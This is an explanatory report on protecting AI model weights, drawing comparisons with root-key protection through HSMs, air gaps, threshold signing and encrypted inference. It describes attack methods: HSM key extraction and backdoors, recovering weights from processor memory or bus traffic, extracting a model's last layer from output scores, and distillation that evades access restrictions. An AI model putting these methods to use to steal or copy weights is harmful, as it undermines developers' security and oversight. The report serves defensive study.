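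The forged tokens were discovered because the State Department, not Microsoft, noticed unusual access to the department's mailboxes in detailed logs that Microsoft sold as a premium feature. The group went back to phishing once Microsoft invalidated the key, so cancelling a stolen key works when one company controls the systems that accept it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended dedicated HSMs "where feasible" but accepted that traditional ones may not be practical at some scales. Where they aren't, it still wanted companies to keep keys in isolated systems and release them as little as possible. It also recommended replacing keys automatically, perhaps every month, and keeping each key's access records for at least two years after the key expires.

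Another of its suggestions, checking tokens against a record of those issued, would catch the use of a stolen key. Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject a token that has a valid signature but no record. This check would catch a thief who signs tokens on their own computer, but it could miss an intruder like DigiNotar's, who gets the real system to do the signing, because the system would record the false token along with the genuine ones.

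### Flaws in the module itself

Flaws in an HSM's firmware can also let attackers steal its keys. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), by the security team at Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, reported 14 vulnerabilities in one HSM model. An attacker who controlled the server could extract every key without a valid password. They could also make the device's future keys predictable and install a backdoor that survived updates.

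The manufacturer, Gemalto, identified the module as a SafeNet ProtectServer and fixed the vulnerabilities with new firmware. The update protected devices that had not yet been attacked, but it would not by itself have removed the backdoor from a device that already had it. The ProtectServer had a level 3 certificate under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, concluded that certification does not guarantee a module's security.

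It is hard to know how common such flaws are. SafeNet had also fixed a serious one in 2015 that put private keys at risk. A Gemalto executive said at the time, in CoinDesk's *Hardware Vulnerability 'Could Compromise Bitcoin Private Keys'*, that flaws in HSMs were quite rare and that no one was known to have exploited this one. But Ledger pointed out that independent researchers seldom test HSMs, which are expensive and usually locked away. The small number of published flaws may therefore partly reflect a lack of independent testing.

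The more software a hardware security module runs, the more flaws it can contain. In the lecture slides *Hardware Security Module* (2025), Mengjia Yan of MIT explains that early devices stored keys and sped up encryption, and that in 1999 IBM introduced one that could also run other programs. Yan presents the choice between fixed and flexible designs as a trade-off between security and usability.

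The best defence against misuse involves the same trade-off. Hurst describes companies that run their own code inside HSMs to require a quorum, limit the rate of requests or restrict the hours of use. Apple uses similar controls to protect iPhone users' account recovery from its own staff. These controls make an attacker's requests less useful, but they add code that must be correct.

Keeping an HSM offline helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. Ledger's attack started from control of the server, but ICANN locks its HSMs in a safe between ceremonies, so an attacker who knew of a serious flaw would still have great difficulty reaching one.

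### When the algorithm fails

An HSM cannot help if someone finds a way to compute the private key from the public one. AI systems made progress on this kind of problem in 2026:

- **Factoring.** In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number from a set of public challenges for RSA, a common signature method, and said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys (PostQuantum.com, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).
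- **Lattices.** In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had recovered working signing keys from two public keys for HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on lattice problems, though *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) stresses that this affected no deployed system. After Anthropic published further lattice results in November, NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed them and remained confident in its standards.

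In its certified configuration, the nShield 5s requires RSA signing keys to be at least 2,048 bits long, which makes them far harder to break than 1,024-bit keys. But RSA is being phased out because a large enough quantum computer could break it at any practical key length. According to CyberScoop, the US government is due to formally deprecate it by 2030.

Owners of HSMs therefore need to be able to change algorithms. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) treats this as a hardware and firmware problem as well as a software one. Some modules can get a new algorithm through a firmware update, while others need replacing. A module that accepts updates must also reliably reject an attacker's firmware, which the model that Ledger tested failed to do. For a root key, the owner must then generate a new key and persuade everyone who relies on the old one to accept it. Replacing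 the DNS root key took well over a year, even though the algorithm stayed the same.

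## Why can't the weights of a working model stay offline or fit inside such a module?

The weights of a working model are far too large for a hardware security module (HSM), and the model uses them too often for anyone to keep them offline. Either problem would be manageable alone. A certificate authority's subordinate keys are in constant use, but they are small enough to sit in an HSM connected to its servers. A company's archive may be enormous, but the company can lock the drives in a vault if nobody needs them for months.

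### Billions of times larger than a key

A modern private key is often 256 bits, or 32 bytes, long. A model's size depends on how many weights it has, usually given as its number of parameters, and how much space each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, about 31 billion times the size of the key.

A trillion parameters is a realistic size for a model. The French company Mistral launched a model of that size, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's documentation, *Kimi K3*. Most of these take up only about half a byte each, so the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That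 is still about 49 billion times the size of a 32-byte key. Both companies published their weights, so those weights don't need protecting, but their size is a useful guide to the size of models whose developers keep such details secret.

The largest HSM in one Thales range has 64 megabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights would fill about 24,000 of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, allows at most 16,666 keys in a cluster of HSMs. At 32 bytes each, that many keys would take up about half a megabyte.

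HSMs have little memory because keys are small. A manufacturer could add more, but an HSM protects a key by doing the signing itself, so an HSM for weights would also have to run the model.

The developer could instead store the encrypted weights on ordinary disks and pass them through an HSM for decryption. The fastest Thales HSM performs 17,000 operations a second with AES-GCM, a common encryption method. If each operation handled 10 kilobytes, decrypting all of Kimi K3 would take about two and a half hours. That delay might be acceptable for a secret used once a quarter, but a model needs its weights many times a second. Microsoft advises customers with large amounts of data to keep only a top-level key in the HSM and use it to encrypt the lower-level keys that protect the data.

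### Reading the weights for every token

ICANN needed the DNS root key for only minutes at Ceremony 60, but a language model uses its weights to produce every token. A dense model, the simplest design, uses all of them each time. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, gives the example of a dense model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The processor has to read all 140 gigabytes of weights to produce a single token. The model's stored data about the conversation so far, called the KV cache, and its other working data add less than 1.4 gigabytes.

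Most of the largest models reduce this traffic with a design called mixture of experts. These models divide most of their weights into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts in each layer for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token. In total, it uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, and Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of a trillion.

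Suppose a model uses 32 billion one-byte parameters for each token, so it reads 32 gigabytes per token. If it produces 50 tokens a second for one user, which is faster than most people read, it reads 1.6 terabytes every second.

Few kinds of memory can supply data that quickly. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for several. A flash storage card can hold about 4 terabytes, enough for the whole model, but reads only about 4 gigabytes a second. At that speed, each token would take eight seconds and a 300-token answer would take 40 minutes. A stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory, which sits right beside the processor, supplies about 1.6 terabytes a second but holds only 48 gigabytes. The router may pick any of the experts for the next token, so all of them must be in this memory. If the model in the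 example has a trillion parameters, it needs about 21 stacks.

Even with this memory, the processor spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive. Ma and Patterson note that, on one measure, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold. A security measure that halved the speed at which the processor could read weights would therefore nearly halve its output speed. An HSM's owner can accept slow, careful handling of a key because the HSM needs to read only 32 bytes of key for each signature.

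Real systems read even more than the example. The team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, measured 118 tokens a second for a single user of Kimi K3 on 16 processors (*Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). At half a byte each, 104 billion parameters come to 52 gigabytes per token, so the processors together read at least 6 terabytes a second. The true figure is higher because parts of the model use two bytes per parameter, according to *Kimi-K3*, NVIDIA's instructions for running it.

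Speculative decoding lets a model produce several tokens each time it reads its weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. With this technique, Kimi K3 reached 370 tokens a second. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and 2.6 on creative writing, so it still read its weights roughly a hundred times a second.

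The processor also needs the weights in readable form, because it multiplies by the numbers themselves. Even if the memory is encrypted, the processor must decrypt the weights before using them. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write that the software usually loads the weights into the processors' memory when the service starts and leaves them there, unencrypted and unchanged, for as long as the service runs.

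### What batching changes

A developer usually runs a model for many users at once. The software groups their requests into a batch and generates the next token for all of them in one step. In a dense model, the processors read the weights once per step and use them for every request, so serving 64 users takes little more memory traffic than serving one.

In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens need different experts, so a larger batch reads more of the model. Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, give a formula for how much. If each token uses k out of m experts, the chance that a particular token does not use a particular expert is 1 − k/m. If the choices are random and independent, the chance that none of B tokens uses it is (1 − k/m)^B. The share of experts that the batch does use is therefore 1 − (1 − k/m)^B. For Kimi K3, where k is 16 and m is 896, this gives:

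| Users in the batch | Share of experts read per step | Share per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 32 | 44% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 68% | 1.1% |
| 256 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 1,024 | practically 100% | 0.1% |

As the batch grows, the processors read less of the model per user but more of it in total at each step. With a few hundred users, almost all of the model is in use almost all of the time, so the developer can't keep most of the experts in slower or better-guarded storage and fetch them when needed.

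Real routers favour some experts, so the share of experts read rises more slowly with batch size than the formula predicts. Park and colleagues tested a smaller model that uses 8 of 256 experts. For a batch of 64, the formula gives 87%, but they measured about 75%. At their largest batch size, the model read nearly every expert. Another paper, *XShare* (2026), reports that a batch of 32 reads 62% of experts and a batch of 64 reads 95%.

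Batching makes a large model affordable to run. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports that Kimi K3 costs about $0.11 per million tokens on that NVIDIA system at 50 tokens a second per user, and less if users accept slower output. Each conversation also takes up memory, which limits the size of the batch. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on faster inference, reports that a conversation of about 32,000 tokens takes up a gigabyte per user with DeepSeek R1, a 670-gigabyte model.

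ICANN also works in batches, but it signs for a whole quarter at once and can then switch the HSM off. An AI company cannot prepare its answers in advance, because they depend on what customers ask. It can use each reading of the weights to serve many users, but it has to keep reading them for as long as the service is running.

### Splitting and copying the weights

Before language models, Ma and Patterson write, inference in a data centre usually ran on one chip. Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors, and needs at least 16 of the older B200s, according to vLLM. Software can split it among them in two main ways, and often combines the two:

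- **Tensor parallelism** gives each processor a slice of every layer. The processors all work on the same token and combine their partial results before going on to the next layer.
- **Expert parallelism** gives each processor a set of whole experts. The software sends each token's intermediate results to the processors that hold the experts it needs, and then collects the output.

In both cases the processors exchange data at nearly every layer. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so at 118 tokens a second they exchange results at least about 11,000 times a second. A sealed box around one processor would need very fast connections to all the others, whereas an HSM needs only a slow link and a short list of commands. The alternative is to seal the whole group of processors and their links in one box, which would be at least the size of a large server.

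According to Ma and Patterson, Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by building very large chips with enough fast memory for everything. Language models soon outgrew the chips, and both companies had to add external memory.

Splitting a model across processors also doesn't protect it the way splitting a key does. Someone with fewer Shamir shares than the threshold learns nothing about the key, but each processor holds actual weights, so a thief who copies an eighth of the memory gets about an eighth of the model. That may not be enough to run the model, but the thief can keep it and steal more later.

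Running a model usually takes more than one copy of its weights. CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors, offers a service for running Kimi K3. The customer uploads the weights to CoreWeave's storage and lets the service read them, and the service loads a copy onto each group of processors. A copy needs at least eight processors, so a rack of 72 can hold nine copies, or about 14 terabytes of weights. Large services use several racks, and ten full racks would hold 90 copies, plus the one in storage.

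CoreWeave's software can add copies of a model when demand rises and remove them when it falls. An authority gathers keyholders to restore a root key. If an AI company had to do the same every time a server loaded the weights, it could not respond quickly to a rise in traffic or replace a broken server quickly.

Many of these copies are also on hardware that belongs to someone else. Jain and colleagues point out that a developer who rents processors controls the software on them but not the building, the servers or the links between the servers. They cite an earlier attack, Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the data that passed between a server's main processor and its graphics processor. They also explain that a thief with a raw copy of a processor's memory can work out where each layer begins, because the software stores the weights in large continuous blocks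 and in a predictable order.

### Who else needs the weights

Serving customers uses the most copies, but a developer's own staff and software need the weights for several other kinds of work.

Training changes the weights constantly. Mistral trained its trillion-parameter model on 4,000 processors for about two months, according to Franzen. Hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026). The training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from which it can resume. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. One from near the end of training would be almost as valuable to a thief as the final version.

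Training often continues after a model's launch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the public preview and the release of the weights, which improved its scores on coding and cyber defence. Fine-tuning a model for a particular purpose also means loading the weights, changing them and saving a new version.

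Engineers create additional versions of a model when they make it cheaper to run. Park and colleagues removed half of the experts from their test model for the stage that generates text, which made that stage up to 1.8 times faster with little loss of accuracy. If the original model were secret, a smaller version like this would need as much protection because it can do nearly the same work.

Evaluation, or testing what a model can do and how it behaves, is easier to do without direct access to the weights. Most tests need only the model's answers, so testers can use the same kind of interface as customers. Testing how easily a thief could remove the model's safeguards is an exception, because the tester has to train the model further.

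Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works from its internal calculations. Some of this research needs only the intermediate results of a run, which an interface could return without exposing the weights, but some needs the weights themselves. For example, *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper on model design, analyses 186 sets of weights that determine which earlier layers Kimi K3 draws on. The researchers could not have read these values from the model's answers, but Moonshot had published the weights.

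An interface that returns only answers would therefore work for customers and most testers, but not for the people who train the model, compress it or study its internals. Not all of these groups need their own copies, and a developer can move their work onto guarded servers. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a cross-industry group working towards SL5, said that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops and that she expected companies to move those weights back into data centres.

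### Would an air gap solve the problem?

A developer could put the processors, storage and staff in an air-gapped facility, which has no connection to any outside network. Thiergart mentions air gaps as a possible part of SL5.

A root key is kept offline more strictly than air-gapping alone requires. ICANN's HSMs are air-gapped even during a ceremony, and between ceremonies they are also switched off and locked away. In an air-gapped data centre, a working model's weights are in the memory of running processors day and night.

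An air gap would still be a major improvement. It would remove the kind of indirect network route that DigiNotar's intruder used, so a thief would have to use people, equipment or storage devices that enter the building.

At a large AI site, however, people and equipment enter all the time. If hardware fails every day, technicians keep bringing in new parts and taking out broken ones, some of which may have held weights. The site also needs software updates, any of which could contain an attacker's code. Witnesses could not check all of this as closely as they check a key ceremony.

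The isolated area may also have to cover more than one building. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together. The developer would then have to protect the cables as well as the buildings. According to Thiergart, it would also be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to a remote site next to the processors.

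Serving anyone outside the facility is harder still. ICANN can carry its signatures out on a USB stick because they fit in a small file and Verisign doesn't need them for weeks. A developer could do the same for work that can wait, such as a set of research problems that staff carry in one week and bring out solved the next. This wouldn't work for a customer who expects a reply within seconds, or for an AI agent that has to look up documents and use other companies' software while it works.

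Customers like these need a live connection that carries requests in and answers out, so the facility is no longer air-gapped. The developer can limit and closely monitor that connection. Guo and Tomlinson's design sends all requests through a gateway that can screen and record them, and they note that high-security sites can limit how fast data passes in or out. In 2025, Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at all under SL5 as an open question.

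A developer could also train and study its models in an air-gapped facility and serve customers from ordinary data centres. The air gap would protect unreleased models, checkpoints and experiments. But to launch a model, the developer would have to copy its weights to the connected data centres, where a thief could try to steal them without entering the air-gapped facility.

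## Do weights have anything like a subordinate key?

A certificate authority that has to work from a connected data centre sends a subordinate key there and leaves the root key in the safe. An AI company that launches a model sends the weights themselves, so whoever steals the copy in the data centre has the whole model. The company could limit what a thief gets by sending something lesser, such as a smaller model, but it could not revoke either model after a theft.

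### What delegation depends on

Delegation from a root key works because a subordinate key has four properties:

1. It is a separate secret. The authority generates it independently, so a thief who copies it learns nothing about the root key.
2. It can do the daily work.
3. It has a limited scope and an expiry date.
4. The authority can revoke it.

Like a subordinate key, a served copy of a model does the daily work. But it has the same weights as the original, so it has all of the original's abilities. It has no expiry date, and the company cannot cancel a stolen copy.

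Revocation doesn't work for stolen weights because a model's answers are useful without anyone else accepting them. A signature is useful only if others accept it, so a certificate authority can revoke a key by telling browsers to stop accepting its signatures. If a stolen model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the flaw is there whether or not anyone approves of the model, and nobody has to check a certificate before exploiting it.

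Some outside parties could do limited checks on models. A developer can put a watermark in a model so that its copies can be traced. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a paper on distributing models securely, describes a watermark as an identifiable pattern in a model's behaviour or weights that lets the owner prove where a copy came from. A cloud company that recognised a stolen model by its watermark could refuse to run it. This would hinder a criminal who has to rent processors, but not a state with its own data centres. Chip makers could also build processors that run only certified models. This would give them much the same power over models that browser makers have over certificates, but a thief could still use processors already sold.

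An API key is the closest thing an AI company has to a subordinate key. It is a short secret, tied to a customer's account, that the customer's software uses to identify itself to the company's servers. The company can set speed and spending limits on the key and cancel it at once. Someone who steals it can misuse the model for a while but doesn't get the weights. However, an API key delegates only the use of the model, and the company's servers still need a full copy of the weights to run it.

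### A smaller model in place of the strongest one

The company could withhold its strongest model from customers and serve them a smaller one, perhaps trained on the larger model's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes such training, called distillation, as a way to preserve selected skills in a system that costs less to run.

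Of all the substitutes, the smaller model comes closest to a subordinate key. It has its own weights, and a thief who steals them gets only a permanent copy of the smaller model and cannot compute the larger model's weights from it.

The capabilities that make a smaller model useful to customers also make it valuable to a thief. To take over more of the strongest model's daily work, the smaller model has to become more capable, which makes its theft more harmful. A subordinate key doesn't have this problem, because it can sign millions of certificates a day without becoming any more like the root key. Customers who need the strongest model may also go to a competitor that offers one.

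A smaller model is also less strictly limited than a subordinate key. A browser rejects any certificate the key signs outside its permitted scope, but a model that a company distils for writing software will probably still contain a good deal of knowledge about other subjects, and a thief can train it further on whatever it lacks.

### A compressed copy

Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. For example, they might replace 0.7312, stored in two bytes, with the nearest of 16 permitted values, which needs only half a byte. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per weight, instead of 5.6 terabytes at two bytes.

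Compressing a model saves money but makes security slightly worse. A thief who steals the compressed copy cannot recover the exact original weights, but has little reason to want them, because the copy does nearly everything the original does. The file is also a quarter of the size, so it is easier to smuggle out. The same is true when engineers remove parts of a model. Park and colleagues cut half of a model's experts with little loss of accuracy.

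### An adapter kept apart from the base model

Developers can adapt a model to a particular job without changing its original weights. They train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and add its effect to that of the base model. Suppose one layer is a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers. A common kind of adapter represents changes to this grid with two narrow grids, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, which together have 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as the full grid.

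An adapter is therefore small enough to guard more closely than the base model, and it is useless by itself. But it is usually the wrong part to guard, because a thief who gets only the base model has nearly all of the general ability that made the model expensive and can train a new adapter.

The arrangement makes sense when the base model is public and the adapter contains the secret, such as what a hospital's model learned from patient records. *CryptPEFT* (2025) builds a private inference system around this kind of training. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related design in which the customer runs most of the model. For the private layers, the customer sends encrypted data to the server, which applies its secret weights and returns an encrypted result. The customer then decrypts the result and continues the calculation.

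A developer with a secret base model could instead hold back a part that the model can't work without. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps a model's most sensitive weights in a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates and encrypts a running program's memory, and leaves the rest on a graphics processor. The model took about twice as long to respond as it did on the graphics processor alone. A thief who copied the graphics processor's memory would get an incomplete model, so the protection depends on how hard the missing part is to rebuild. The thief might be able to rebuild it by training only that part and leaving the stolen weights unchanged, which should take much less computation than training a whole model.

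### Weights tied to particular hardware

A developer could also store the weights in a form that only certain processors can use. For example, each processor could contain a secret key and decrypt the weights as it loads them. A thief who took the stored file could not then use it without one of those processors.

But a processor has to multiply by the unencrypted weights. If it keeps them in its memory after decrypting them, a thief who reads that memory gets weights that run on any suitable hardware. A processor could instead keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt each one only at the moment of use, which would force the thief to attack the chip itself. Either way, the hardware protects the full model but doesn't create a less valuable version that the developer could risk losing in its place.

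### Signing with a key that no machine has

Besides delegating, the owner of a root key can use threshold signing, in which several machines each hold a share of the key and produce signatures together without ever rebuilding it. ICANN's recovery shareholders, by contrast, would have to rebuild a key from their shares before anyone could use it.

In the earlier Schnorr example, the private key was x = 5, the one-time secret number was k = 8 and the hash was e = 3, so the signature was s = k + ex = 23. Suppose machine A has 2 as its share of x and 3 as its share of k, while machine B has 3 and 5. Machine A computes 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 and machine B computes 5 + 3 × 3 = 14. The results add up to 23, the same signature as before. A thief would have to break into both machines to get the key. More elaborate versions let any M out of N machines sign, and the machines need to exchange only a few short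 messages.

Running a model in the same way would be very useful. No server would ever have the weights, so an attacker who took over one would get nothing. Cryptographers have two working methods for this, but both are far too slow for a large model.

### Inference on secret-shared weights

In the scheme *Comet* (2025) describes, the model's owner splits every weight into shares and gives one set to each of at least two servers. The user splits the prompt in the same way. The servers then work through the model layer by layer, each using its own shares.

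Threshold signing takes little computation because the formula only adds secret numbers and multiplies them by e, which both machines know. To run a model, the servers also have to multiply secret numbers together. Suppose they hold a weight of 7 as the shares 3 and 4, and an intermediate result of 5 as the shares 1 and 4. The product, 35, is the sum of 3 × 1, 3 × 4, 4 × 1 and 4 × 4. Server A can compute 3 × 1 and server B can compute 4 × 4, but each of the other two products needs a number from both servers. The servers can't reveal the intermediate result to each other, because someone who saw enough of these results could solve for the weights.

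The two servers disguise their shares with random numbers prepared in advance, exchange the disguised shares, and then correct for the disguise. They can use each set only once. A model also often has to treat negative numbers differently from positive ones, which is harder still because neither server can tell from its own share whether the true number is negative.

The servers' operators must also not collude. If one company ran both servers, an intruder who controlled its network, or a single powerful administrator, could collect both sets of shares. A quorum whose members all have the same employer has the same weakness.

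### Inference on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. As a toy example, an owner encrypts 5 by adding a secret 100, and 3 by adding a secret 200. A server that sees only 105 and 203 adds them to get 308. The owner subtracts 300 and gets 8. Real schemes also allow multiplication, but only a limited number of times before the server has to run a slow step to refresh the encrypted number. These schemes can't directly calculate many of the functions in a language model, so engineers replace those functions with approximations made of additions and multiplications.

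A developer could in principle encrypt the weights like this and keep the decryption key in an HSM meant to decrypt only the model's answers. However, the HSM would have trouble distinguishing an encrypted answer from an encrypted weight, so an intruder on the server could submit the weights as answers and have them decrypted bit by bit. The design would still need strict limits on what the HSM decrypts to prevent this misuse.

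### How slow are these methods?

The largest models in the main published results have 7 or 8 billion parameters. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey from November, reports that a system called PUMA was the first to run a 7-billion-parameter model, and that most tests still use models about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million parameters. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made secret-shared inference faster on graphics processors. *Cerium* (2025) and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 under homomorphic encryption.

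| System | Method | Model | Time | Are the weights hidden from the servers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Secret sharing, three servers | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Secret sharing, two servers | GPT-Neo | 5.1 seconds for 128 tokens, after preparation | Not by default |
| *Cerium* | Homomorphic encryption, several graphics processors | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 43 seconds to process a prompt | No |
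| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption, one graphics processor | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 366 seconds to process 128 tokens | No |

At PUMA's speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. Ma and colleagues' system looks much faster, but it used up 65.7 gigabytes of one-time random material for a single 128-token input.

The last column matters most here. Most of this research aims to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model, so the faster systems can leave the weights readable on the server. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that their system does not protect the weights. Encrypting the weights as well would be slower. *CryptoTensors* cites a time of several minutes per pass for fully encrypted inference on a model with only about 100 million parameters.

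The slowdown is hard to put in one figure. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured secret-sharing software at 50 to 200 times slower than ordinary inference, but its tests used small models on one laptop and excluded network delays. By a rough estimate, an ordinary run of the same 128 tokens on the processor Fan and colleagues used would take around a hundredth of a second, so their encrypted run is tens of thousands of times slower.

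Ganji (2025), in the talk *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, disagrees with people who dismiss these methods, arguing that encrypted inference can scale despite its heavy computational demands. Fan and colleagues were 4.5 times faster than an earlier method on identical hardware. But reaching ordinary speed would take about seven more successive improvements of that size, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the model they ran. *TurboFHE* (2026), from November, still calls this kind of inference computationally intensive and memory-demanding. Ganji also warns that someone might extract weights by taking physical measurements of a chip, even while it computes on encrypted data.

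Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference, by hiding prompts, may also make it harder to monitor a model for abuse. A developer who only wanted to protect the weights could avoid this problem by screening each prompt before splitting or encrypting it.

For now, threshold signing has no practical counterpart for a large model. A company could use these methods for a small, very sensitive model that can take minutes to answer.

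### Why answers reveal more than signatures

Even if one of these methods became fast enough, the model would still have to output readable answers. An attacker could collect a million of them as examples of how to do what the model does, whereas collecting signatures doesn't enable an attacker to sign a new message.

Some interfaces once exposed actual weights by returning numerical scores for possible next tokens, as Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model's last layer calculates tens of thousands of these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Suppose there are only two internal numbers, a and b, and three tokens whose scores are a, b and a + b. After a few answers, an observer notices that the third score is always the sum of the other two. This reveals how many internal numbers there are and how the last layer combines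 them.

The researchers used a large-scale version of this calculation to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that cannot be resolved from the scores alone. The method did not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and OpenAI has since retired both models. The concern has shifted from the scores to the text, which a company can't withhold from its customers.

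### The dispute over distillation

A rival needs only that text to distill a model. It sends questions to the stronger model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't always take many answers. AsiaOne's article describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. After translation, these became 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

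On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It also lists the models that the companies allegedly used. For example, it alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

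According to the advisory, the companies got round regional restrictions by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route was blocked, their software switched to another.

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (China Daily, *China slams US allegations on AI distillation*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the reply did not address the allegations against any particular company. Chinese officials had been more specific in private talks in July. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique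 and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Chinese developers have almost certainly trained models on American models' answers, since some have published papers about it. This practice, called distillation, is common elsewhere too and is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. It is harder for outsiders to check whether particular companies did it covertly and on a large scale. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July.

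People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The advisory calls it the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists distillation with smuggled processors, espionage and other American sources of Chinese capability, and calls its influence "plausibly significant".

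The token counts don't show how much the distilled data affects a model. The first stage of training a large model typically uses trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a small addition. But developers can use distilled answers in later stages, where a small number of good examples can teach a model a particular skill. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which nobody outside the companies can do.

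### How a distilled copy differs from stolen weights

RAND counted distillation as a way of acquiring a model, but the result is usually a weaker model that takes more work to get.

| | Stolen weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | All of the original's | Mainly those that the questions covered, and often weaker |
| What the copier still needs | Processors to run the model | A base model of their own, and processors to train and run it |
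| When it is ready | As soon as the copy is complete | After collecting answers and training on them |
| When the developer can interfere | Until the copy has left | Throughout the collection of answers |

A thief with the weights can also study the model's internal calculations, for instance to find prompts that get past its safeguards, and then use them against the developer's own service. Distillation doesn't give access to those calculations. A thief may also be able to steal a model that the developer has never let outsiders use, which outsiders can't distill.

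The defences have little in common either. Stronger vaults and HSMs do nothing against distillation, because the distiller never touches the weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum usage, and to share their findings with other AI companies, since a distiller can spread requests across many providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A company that suspected the wrong account would give a paying customer worse answers without telling them.

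## Which weights can be kept offline, and which ceremony rules suit them?

A developer can keep weights offline as long as nobody needs to run them. Besides the models it serves, a company accumulates several kinds of weights that may sit idle for months or years:

| Weights | When they can go offline |
|---|---|
| Backups of a model in service | At once, since other copies do the work |
| Checkpoints from a finished training run | When engineers no longer expect to resume from them |
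| Retired models | When the company stops running them for anyone |
| Finished models held back from release | When the company's own staff stop running them too |

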